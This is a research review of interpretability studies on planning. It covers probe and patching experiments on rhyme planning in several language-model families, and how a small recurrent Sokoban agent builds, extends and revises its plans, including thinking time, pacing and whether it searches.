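Probes give a different picture of how planning grows with size. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, or probes, to predict features of a model's response from its activity on the prompt alone. These features included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, and aspects of its content and the model's behaviour. The small probes predicted them with high accuracy, and Dong and colleagues regard this as emergent planning.

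Hanna and Ameisen answered with the animal-story experiment, in which probes could often predict the coming animal but patching seldom changed it. Readability didn't always rise with size in that experiment. Among Qwen-3 models, the probes scored about 0.6 at 8B and 32B but below 0.5 at the other sizes, so the 14B model was harder to read than the 8B model even though it was better at planning articles. Some of this unevenness could be noise, because each probe had only a few hundred stories to train on. The reply also covers only one of the properties that Dong and colleagues predicted, so it doesn't rule out that a model uses another, such as an early estimate of how long its answer will be.

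Ma and Rui directly compared the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses, in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70B parameters. They first tested probes on ordinary text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than a baseline that used only word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted ordinary text at that distance. So the models hold an unusual amount of information about later text at the line break.

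Ma and Rui measured how strongly this information is concentrated at the line break by comparing probes there with probes on the first word of the second line. They took the difference in accuracy at whichever layer made it largest. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Choosing the layer this way probably favours larger models a little, because they have more layers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole trend in Gemma-3.

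They then patched activity from a couplet with a different rhyme into the model, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. In one pair of prompts, the first lines ended in *fright* and *fear*, and both second lines began "and hoped that". If the patch worked, the model completed the *fright* couplet with a rhyme for *fear*, such as "someone would appear". The table shows how often this happened when they patched every layer at once.

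| Family | Sizes | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |

Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where patching a single layer produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large, and the rhyme was also readable at its line break, but patching there had almost no effect.

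### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

A transformer processes a text layer by layer, and in each layer attention can copy information from earlier words to later ones. A patch therefore affects the output only if a later step still uses the activity it replaces. In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this largely stops working, and patching the line break starts to work. By that depth the model has copied the rhyme to the line break, and the second line uses that copy. Ma and Rui call this a handoff.

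They traced it to five attention heads, units within a layer that each copy information in their own way. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing the output of the top three or fewer had almost no effect, but replacing the output of the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples.

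In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the last word's activity and recorded what the five heads would then copy. Inserting only this copied activity into an otherwise normal run produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break in the best layer. Adding more heads gave no improvement, and randomly chosen heads had no effect.

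The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. At the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, so the average of 63% is a rough estimate. The handoff is better established, because Ma and Rui repeated the comparison using steering, with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts, and got the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40. Steering at the line break still had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. It is less certain that the same five heads are responsible in general, since a wider range of rhymes might involve others.

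An inserted rhyme could also influence the model even if the model seldom relied on that position normally. Maar and colleagues tested whether Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break by preventing later words from attending to it. The model still rhymed and planned well, as it did when they blocked only the last word of the first line. It failed only when they blocked both. But its wording led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither, so the line break seems to contribute to planning in this model, although the model can plan without it.

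Size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, while Ma and Rui's patches never worked in the larger Gemma-3-12B. In four couplets, two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku also appears to use the line break. Some difference in how these models were built or trained must matter, but nobody has identified it.

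The Qwen3 and Llama-3 models may still plan, even though they rely on the earlier rhyme word. They could be getting either a rhyme they have already chosen or only a sound from that word, and patching the word would change the rhyme in either case. In four of the five successful examples that Ma and Rui print, the patch was in one of the first three layers, where it is almost the same as typing a different word, so any model that can rhyme should respond to it.

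The rise from 1% to 76% in Qwen3 may therefore mainly show that larger models are better at rhyming. Ma and Rui also scored only the final word, so their experiment tests forward planning but doesn't measure whether the words in between prepared for the rhyme.

### Which signs grow with size

| Sign of planning | Where it grows with size | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Article or verb that fits the next word | Qwen-3, in English (Hanna and Ameisen) | Remains unreliable in Spanish up to 14B |
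| New rhyme after steering or patching at the end of the first line | Qwen-3, clearly | Gemma-3 and Llama-3 show no steady rise above about 4B |
| Wording that prepares for a rhyme | Most open models tested, by a lenient measure (Maar and colleagues) | Little of it in Qwen-3 up to 14B, by a stricter one |
| Rhyme readable at the line break | Gemma-3 steadily; Qwen3 and Llama-3 clearly only at the largest size (Ma and Rui) | Qwen3 and Llama-3 up to 8B |
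| Rhyme used from the line break | Appears in Gemma-3 only at 27B | Absent in Qwen3 up to 32B and Llama-3 up to 70B |

The results at the line break fit well with the explanation that planning only becomes easier to read as models grow. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the rhyme is easier to read there in the largest models, but edits at that point have no more effect than in small ones. This explanation can't account for the results for articles and verbs, where larger models choose better and editing the planned word changes the choice. In those cases, planning itself seems to strengthen with size.

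But the evidence for that growth is narrow. It comes mostly from five sizes of one model family, on tasks where the planned word comes next. The best evidence of planning over a whole line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues studied at a single size. Hanna and Ameisen's results are consistent with planning spreading to longer distances as models grow, but the open models in these experiments don't yet show this.

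## How a Sokoban agent builds a plan and what extra thinking time changes

DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than any of these language models, yet researchers can use its internal activity to predict pushes it will make 50 moves later. Because the network is small and its memory is laid out like the board, they have been able to follow a plan from its first signs in the network to the moves that carry it out.

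### Where the network keeps its plan

The memory of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and labelled most of them by what made them active. Twenty channels represent future pushes. If a "push right" channel has a high value at some square, the agent will probably push a box right from that square later in the level. Ten more represent the agent's own future steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. The other 37 mark the next action or the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, or have no clear meaning.

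When a plan is stored as arrows on a map, the arrows conflict if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this by using separate short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for pushes 10 to 50 moves away. At the shared square, the short-term channel for the first push suppresses the short-term channel for the second, so only a long-term channel holds the second push. Once the agent makes the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into its short-term channel.

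When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some of this difference could come from there being more path channels to erase, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies heavily on the path channels to carry its plan from one move to the next, although the others also hold some useful information.

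### How a path grows

The part of the network that reads the board starts the plan by marking a few squares beside each box as possible pushes away from it, and a few squares beside each target as possible pushes towards it. Each layer then updates every square from the three-by-three block around it, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that many kernels linking the path channels extend a path by one square. In simplified form, let *R*(*x*) be the value of a "push right" channel at column *x* of a given row, and *D*(*x*) the value of a "push down" channel at the same square.

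- Pushing a box right from column *x* puts it in column *x* + 1. A forward kernel therefore adds *a* × *R*(*x*) to *R*(*x* + 1), which continues the path to the right.
- A turning kernel adds *b* × *R*(*x*) to *D*(*x* + 1), so that the box goes down after its push to the right.
- A box has to reach column *x* before the agent can push it on from there. A backward kernel therefore adds *a* × *R*(*x*) to *R*(*x* − 1), which extends a path from the target back towards the box.

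Because *a* is larger than *b*, paths tend to go straight until something stops them. The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so this model-free agent has learned part of the rules of Sokoban.

Information can travel only one square in each pass through a layer, so long paths take time to build. On one 20-by-20 board, paths had grown 7 to 10 squares out from the box and the target within four moves.

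On their own, the extension kernels would extend paths through walls and past targets. Other parts of the network prevent this by subtracting from the path channels at those squares. If this makes a value negative, the kernels also spread the negative value back along the path that led there. This weakens the path, sometimes as far back as the last junction, where another route can then replace it.

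Taufeeque and colleagues followed one such case on the larger board. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for going straight are larger. It met a wall, turned, and met another wall. A strong negative value appeared at that wall and spread back along the path to the junction, where the alternative path then became active. This new path joined the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed path and planned to push the box through the wall.

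They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path had just lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. Making that square positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels have other uses, which may explain the lower figure. The results show that negative values often cause a path to fade, but they don't measure how often the network backtracks in ordinary play, because the researchers chose moments that already looked like backtracking.

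### One box, tick by tick

A box can also have two possible paths. When it does, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, and the strongest one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this for a box that could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down.

By the second tick of the level, both routes were visible, and "push down" and "push right" had similar values on the box's own square. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extended the routes from both ends and around their corners, stopping at the target and at obstacles. The two routes were equally good, but the "push down" channels happen to reinforce themselves slightly more strongly, so by the sixth tick "push down" was stronger than "push right" on the box's square. The kernels continued to extend the plan until the eighth tick. When the researchers removed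 the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

A move takes three ticks, so the agent made its first move before the network settled on a route. That did no harm here, but in a harder level an early push could have made the puzzle unsolvable.

The network still has to turn the box's path into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the network copies each planned push into the agent's channels, shifted by one square. Similar extension kernels then build a path from the agent to the box. A few other channels pick out the part of this path at the agent's current square, which gives the next move. As the agent and boxes move, the new picture of the board erases the finished part of the plan.

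Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points to check that this wasn't peculiar to one network. An automatic labelling method found 21 to 31 channels for future pushes and 6 to 8 for agent steps in each of the five networks. The extension kernels appeared in all of them, and the suppression between directions in at least most. However, all five share one design and one set of training levels, and the ablation and backtracking results come from the original network.

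The account also explains why the original network fails on large zig-zag levels, where the agent must take boxes through a series of long lanes. The network solves these levels on boards up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, the values in the path channels fade as the path gets longer, and the plan never reaches the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck on a wrong path and make the activity chaotic.

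### Changing the plan changes the moves

Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent take the longer of two routes in two sets of 200 levels. In one set the agent chose between routes for walking to the boxes, and in the other it chose between routes for pushing one box to a target. Each set had 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares on the short route. "Never" means no future step or push at that square. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent acted on it. They edited one layer at a time. The table gives the share of levels the agent solved by the long route, with random vectors as the control.

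| Layer edited | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. The controls for walking routes are harder to interpret because success rates varied so much among the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. But the probe vectors beat the average control in every layer, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour.

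These were simple levels. In the box levels, three of the four boxes started next to their targets. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard set of ordinary levels, and made smaller edits. If *h* is the network's activity at a square and *p* the probe's vector for a direction, they changed the activity to

*h* + *p* × max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²,

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score, *h* · *p*, to a chosen level *α*. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

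Their probe for the direction of future pushes reached an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. When they edited the activity to change a push, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures seemed to occur when the new push would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by putting a box against a wall it later had to leave. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked, which gave a best-case figure of 82.5%. This more generous measure is reasonable if the rest of the plan can override a disastrous push. Edits based on a probe for the agent's own steps had much less effect, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case, which suggests that the plan consists mainly of box movements.

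In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases by directly editing the channels that represent box paths. The result was similar with a probe, and the margins of error overlap, so the advantage of editing channels is uncertain for boxes. The advantage is clearer for the agent's own steps, where the score was 53.2% with channel edits and 20.7% with the probe. They argue that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels that hold only the next action worked about 99% of the time, but these edits show where the network stores its next move and provide little evidence about planning.

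### What improves during thinking steps

Guez and colleagues reported a gain of about 5% from extra thinking time in five trained DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. A plain LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a single list of numbers with no map of the board, did not improve. Repeated computation therefore helps only if the network has learned a procedure that makes progress when repeated.

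The 2024 replication by Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar result. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. In a collection of puzzles by other designers, the agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while it needed 128 to solve another.

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and used probes to decode its plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same, and also found that the plans grew longer as the agent computed. They measured a plan's length by following the chain of predicted pushes from each box.

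Extra thinking time seems to improve the agent's plans. The agent solves more levels after thinking, and the levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. A rising probe score alone would not show this improvement, because it means only that the plan agrees better with the agent's later moves, which could also happen if the network were just settling on a choice, good or bad.

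Longer plans help because the first push can block a later one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. A short plan may connect only one box to a nearby target and leave out the route that another box will need. If the agent has time to extend the plan to the other boxes, a conflict between routes can affect which push it makes first.

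In one level, for example, the agent without thinking time first moved box C one square to the right. When it then tried to push box A to its target, it blocked box B from reaching its target, which made the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, it began with A, which left room for B and then C. The thinking steps also shortened some solutions by removing detours before the first push. In another level they made the solution longer, because the agent began with the wrong box and had to walk back for the others.

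A gain from extra thinking time shows only that something in the network's memory improves, which need not be a plan. A network that gradually identified which squares trap boxes, without representing any sequence of pushes, would also solve more levels after a pause. The evidence that DRC(3,3) improves a plan combines this gain with decoded plans and with edits that change what the agent does.

A network can also have a plan without benefiting from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves, on the same levels. Thinking steps cannot help it because it starts afresh from each picture. A probe could still predict its future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5, and the predictions improved through the network's early and middle layers. The ResNet seems to build its plan within a single move, though the probe's result doesn't show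 that the ResNet uses the plan.

### Pacing as a way to gain time

At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and think training favoured it because it gives the network time to improve its plan before a push that it can't undo.

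They recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. In the hard levels, the decoded plan was worse when a cycle began than at similar moments in other play, with F1 scores of 51.1 and 68.1. During cycles, its score then rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares outside cycles. They compared steps at the same point in a level because plans change faster early on.

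A plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, so faster improvement during cycles doesn't prove that pacing caused it. Experiments that changed the agent's thinking time are more convincing. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that the agent would otherwise have made in its first five moves. In another test, the agent was held still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of cases, it then made the same moves as it would have made after the cycle for 30 steps or more, which is about the length of a typical solution to an easy level.

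They also trained new agents for 800 million steps with an added "do nothing" action. The original agent had no such action, so it had to walk to gain time. The penalty for moving was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs for each value. When the penalty for doing nothing was lower, agents did it more often, and it replaced many of the steps spent walking in cycles. The total number of steps in cycles, including those spent waiting, stayed about the same or fell slightly.

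Even the smallest penalty for waiting lowered the agent's score, so an agent that had no use for the time would have scored higher by continuing with the level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents walk in cycles to gain time. But some cycles remained at every penalty, so a few are probably accidental. The agents in this experiment solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

The agent may pace because it keeps moving while no push has enough support in its plan, without separately deciding to stall. Nobody has traced how this works inside the network. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes, so the network may not represent that the agent is pacing.

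Forced thinking steps partly replace time that the agent would otherwise have taken by pacing. The 4.7% gain therefore measures the value of time beyond what the agent already takes, and probably understates how much the agent depends on repeated computation.

### Does the agent search?

Researchers agree that DRC(3,3) forms a plan that influences its actions, but they disagree on whether it finds that plan by search. Bush and colleagues think its method closely resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two paths meet. When they decoded the agent's plans at each tick, they saw paths grow from boxes and from targets, often for several boxes at once.

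Bush and colleagues also saw the network abandon attractive but impossible plans. In one level, its first plan was to push a box down into a corridor and then along it to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it to push it along. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. They take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, although they designed these levels to make the plans easy to see.

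In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked more directly for signs that the network evaluates plans, and found none. If the network compares plans by how much reward they should bring, its activity should contain a value for each rival plan. Probes that read the whole board could predict the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent would visit. Probes that read one square at a time did worse and showed no sign of picking up the values of different plans. The researchers did see the network replace one plan with another, but never found two plans present at once.

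They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines the most promising positions first. If the agent searched similarly, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. They report no correlation in the text, although the figure caption mentions a weak one in part of the data. From all this, they concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search.

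The A* result is weak evidence against search in general. A* examines one position at a time, whereas DRC(3,3) extends many paths at once, so the time DRC(3,3) needs should depend more on the length of those paths than on the number of positions A* would examine. This fits the finding that thinking steps help most in levels with long solutions.

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found rival routes active at the same time, a mechanism that chooses between them, and backtracking from dead ends. Given this evidence, they now call the agent a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches. They think the strength of a path in these channels works somewhat like an estimate of its value. Obstacles lower it, targets raise it, and the network selects the strongest path.

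One of their own experiments shows how limited this evaluation is. They started the network with two partly finished routes for a box, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network took the longer route. When the long route needed three more and the short one two, it took the short one. The network seems to take whichever path connects first, with some advantage for straight ones. This usually favours short routes, since they take less time to build, but the network doesn't appear to compare the lengths of finished routes, even though each step lowers the score.

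Whether this counts as search depends on how evaluation is defined. The network generates several partial plans, drops those that run into walls, and selects one of the rest. That meets most of the 2024 definition, but the choice must also be based on predicted outcomes, and path strength is only a rough proxy for those. The known mechanism is also too simple to explain everything that Bush and colleagues saw. In the corridor example, no walls blocked the box's path, but the agent couldn't get behind the box.

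Most of the evidence that the agent chooses between rival plans concerns routes for a single box. A hard level also requires the agent to push the boxes in a workable order, and the agent sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what makes the network switch when it does, so we don't know whether the network compares plans for the whole level or only routes for each box.

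## Separating the effect of network size from the effect of training

Most of what researchers know about how DRC(3,3) builds its plans comes from one design and one set of training levels. To separate the effects of network size and training, they need to vary one and keep the other fixed. This is easier with DRC agents than with language models, because researchers can add layers and ticks separately and choose which levels the agent trains on.

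### Parameters, layers and ticks

An agent's total parameter count is a poor guide to its capacity for planning. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, DRC(1,1) has 987,525 parameters and DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125. The difference comes from two extra recurrent layers, so each layer has about 149,000 parameters. Most of the other parameters, about 820,000, connect the last layer to a block that picks the move. DRC(3,3) has only 30% more parameters in total, but three times as many in the layers that build the plan.

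Those layers seem to do much of the planning by themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the block that picks the move and instead used small probes for the next action at each square, with a few weights to combine their outputs. The altered agent could play on boards of any size. Among levels by other designers, it solved 221 of the 486 that fit on the original board and 64 of the 484 that were both wider and taller than that board.

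Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million parameters for their ResNet, but the replication's version has 3.07 million. The original team has since confirmed that some of its published counts were typographical errors. DRC(3,3) solved more levels than the ResNet in both studies. The ResNet was 25 times the size of DRC(3,3) by the original counts, but less than two and a half times its size by the replication's.

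Guez and colleagues compared three agents that each make nine layer passes per move. On the unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended with similar performance, and DRC(1,9) did worse than both. DRC(1,9) has the same parameters as DRC(1,1) but uses them nine times per move, so repetition could not fully make up for having fewer weights. When the two larger agents were trained on medium levels for a billion moves, DRC(9,1) solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%.

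More weights therefore helped when the number of passes stayed the same. But each added layer brings both weights and a stage of processing, so these comparisons don't show which one helped. Testing a single layer with more channels would separate the two effects.

The form of the memory can matter more than its size. A plain LSTM with three layers, three ticks and roughly the same published parameter count as DRC(3,3) solved 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion moves, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. Computation outside the network can also make up for a small network. When Guez and colleagues ran a hand-written tree search that used DRC(1,1) to suggest moves, it solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours. DRC(9,1) by itself solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

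### Plans inside the other networks

These results are all behavioural. For internal evidence, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), a DRC(9,1) and a ResNet and repeated their probes and edits on each. Taufeeque and colleagues probed a DRC(1,1).

| Network | Layer passes per move | Can probes read a plan? | Do edits change the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | Nearby pushes well, distant ones less well | No edits reported |
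| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Yes, more often for walking than for boxes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | Yes, but only in layers 6 to 9 | Yes, with box routes easiest to change at layer 6 |
| ResNet with 24 blocks | 48 | Yes, best for boxes around block 10 | Yes, very reliably at the first block |

An agent can evidently learn to plan with only one recurrent layer, only one tick per move, or no memory between moves. The ResNet result is useful because Taufeeque and colleagues had shown only that a ResNet's future pushes are readable. They had not tested whether the network uses this information.

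A weakness is that the edits worked very well at the first block, where probes read the plan less accurately than they do later. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts its plan there and refines it afterwards. But they had to multiply the probe vectors by four, and a strong edit that early might resemble a change to the board, such as a new wall, more than a change of plan.

DRC(1,1) is the clearest case of a small network with a weaker plan. The probe for its box pushes reached an F1 score of 72.3, compared with 86.4 for DRC(3,3), and did worst on distant pushes. DRC(1,1) was scored on medium levels and DRC(3,3) on hard ones, so the real difference may be larger. With extra thinking time, DRC(3,3) solves levels that need longer solutions. DRC(1,1) also solves more levels, but the additional levels don't need longer solutions, on average, than the ones it could already solve.

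How fast information travels could explain this. A path grows by about one square per layer pass, so DRC(1,1) can extend it by only one square per move, while DRC(3,3) can extend it by several. If so, DRC(1,1) is limited more by the time it has to extend its plan than by the number of parameters it has to store one. DRC(1,1) may also have trained badly. Its results varied widely between training runs and didn't match the original results, whereas those for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet did.

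DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) differ most in how much they gain from thinking time. With five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) solved 0.8% more of the medium levels and DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more. The extra steps gave each network 45 more layer passes, and both had trained for 100 million moves.

The larger network, DRC(9,1), is the stronger player, solving 94.2% of new unfiltered levels against 84.9% for DRC(1,9), but it takes more moves to form a plan. Only a few of its layers hold the plan, and each runs once per move, while the one layer that holds the plan in DRC(1,9) runs nine times. DRC(9,1) may gain more from a pause because its plan is less complete when it has to make its first move, rather than because it is better at planning.

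The gain from extra thinking time would then depend on how unfinished the plan is at the start, so a larger gain wouldn't necessarily mean better planning. DRC(1,9)'s decoded plans became more accurate during the thinking steps, even though it solved hardly any more levels. With only one trained agent of each kind, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

### Network size and the number of training levels

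Guez and colleagues also varied both size and training pressure. They trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on each of their three sets of levels (900,000, 10,000 and 1,000), then tested all six combinations on the same new levels.

The generalisation gap is the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of new levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network generalised better with all three training sets, and reducing the number of levels widened the gap much more for the smaller network. Results were very similar in Boxworld, a game in which the agent must open coloured boxes in the right order.

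This is the opposite of the usual worry that a larger network will memorise more. It also counts against the suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues that small networks will favour general procedures because they have to compress their behaviour. One possible explanation is that both agents have the same large block for picking moves, with more than enough parameters to learn many special cases. If only DRC(3,3) can also build long plans, DRC(1,1) has to rely more on memorised details of particular levels.

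Adding boxes gave a similar result. Guez and colleagues trained both agents with four boxes and tested them with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5% and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5%.

Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large set works as a natural curriculum, because it contains enough easy levels for an agent to succeed at early and build on. The number of levels therefore affects both how much an agent gains from a general method and how easily it can learn one.

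The experiment suggests that capacity and training pressure interact, since the effect of training on fewer levels depended on the network. But DRC(3,3) has both more layers and more ticks than DRC(1,1), so comparing them changes two things at once. The measure is also behavioural, and nobody has reported whether the DRC(3,3) trained on 1,000 levels has a weaker plan than the one trained on 900,000, or no plan at all.

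### The same network with different training

A more direct test of training pressure keeps the network the same and changes its training levels. After a billion moves on medium levels, the original DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of new medium levels. The replication's DRC(3,3), trained on the easier unfiltered levels, solved 70.4% after about the same number of moves. The two studies used different step penalties, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC(3,3) learned at a rate compatible with the original's when both trained on unfiltered levels.

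Training on harder levels seems to add about 20 percentage points with no change in network size. This could reflect better planning or just more practice with that kind of level. Both groups probed only DRC agents trained on unfiltered levels, so their results can't show whether training on harder levels lengthens an agent's plans.

Bush and colleagues probed a DRC(3,3) trained on a different game, Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and certain pills briefly let it eat the ghosts. The network had the same number of layers and ticks as the Sokoban agent and also trained for 250 million moves.

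The researchers had found plans in Sokoban that covered the rest of the level, but they saw little sign of such plans in this game. Probes did better at predicting only the squares the agent would step on in its next 16 moves. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and the agent revised large parts of them as it played.

This fits the game, because the ghosts in Mini PacMan keep moving and a plan for the next 50 moves would soon be out of date. A Sokoban board changes only when the agent acts, so a plan for the whole level stays valid. How far ahead an agent plans seems to depend on how long a plan stays useful in the task, even when the network's size doesn't change. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They found the 16-move version by trying several targets, and they report no edits, so it is unclear whether the agent uses these paths.

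### When plans appear during training

Training length can also vary while network size stays fixed. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they trained new probes to read its plans and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved after five thinking steps. The probes' success and the number of extra levels solved rose together. Copies whose plans were hard to read gained little from thinking time, and gains became reliable only once the plans were fairly well formed.

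Copies whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also tended to solve more extra levels. This is better evidence of a connection because it relates a change in the plan to a change in performance.

Still, almost everything about an agent improves early in training. A new agent moves erratically, which makes its future hard for any probe to predict, so a rising probe score partly reflects more regular behaviour. The count of extra levels may also exaggerate the gain. Bush and colleagues describe these as levels that the agent failed without thinking steps and solved with them. If they didn't subtract levels that the agent solved without thinking steps and failed with them, any agent whose play changed after a pause would seem to gain something. The edits on the finished agent are stronger evidence that it uses its plan.

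Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that language models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. In Sokoban, however, most of the plan representation appeared within the first fifth of training and improved only slightly after that. When planning greatly improves performance, networks apparently learn it early.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent for much longer, about two billion moves. Most of the thinking-time gain, measured with eight thinking steps, had appeared by 70 million moves, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

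They guess that the agent learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. On this account, it got better at taking the time it needed, for example by pacing, so forced thinking steps added less. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that heuristics replaced planning, since the finished agent still relies heavily on its plan.

A simpler explanation is that the agent fails fewer medium levels as it improves, so extra thinking has fewer failures to correct. The table uses the reported success rates for DRC(3,3). The last column shows the expected gain if extra thinking corrected one in five failures throughout training, which is about the rate in the finished agent (4.7 of the remaining 23.4 percentage points, with six thinking steps).

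| Moves of training | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved | Medium levels failed | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 10.4 |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 33.4% | 6.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 23.4% | 4.7 |

The gain would shrink by more than half with no change in when or how the agent thinks. It would shrink less on hard levels, where the agent should have more failures left to correct. The guess about heuristics could still be right, but it needs separate evidence. Counting cycles in saved copies of the agent would help, because an agent that has learned when to think should cycle more on levels that require thinking and less on the others.

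### Difficulty defined by the networks themselves

Many of these results depend on the difficulty grades, which Guez and colleagues based on which levels two networks failed, first a memoryless DRC(1,1) and then a DRC(3,3). The DRC(1,1) solved about 95% of ordinary levels. The DRC(3,3) trained on ordinary and medium levels until it solved about 85%, and the hard set consists of 3,332 medium levels that it then failed.

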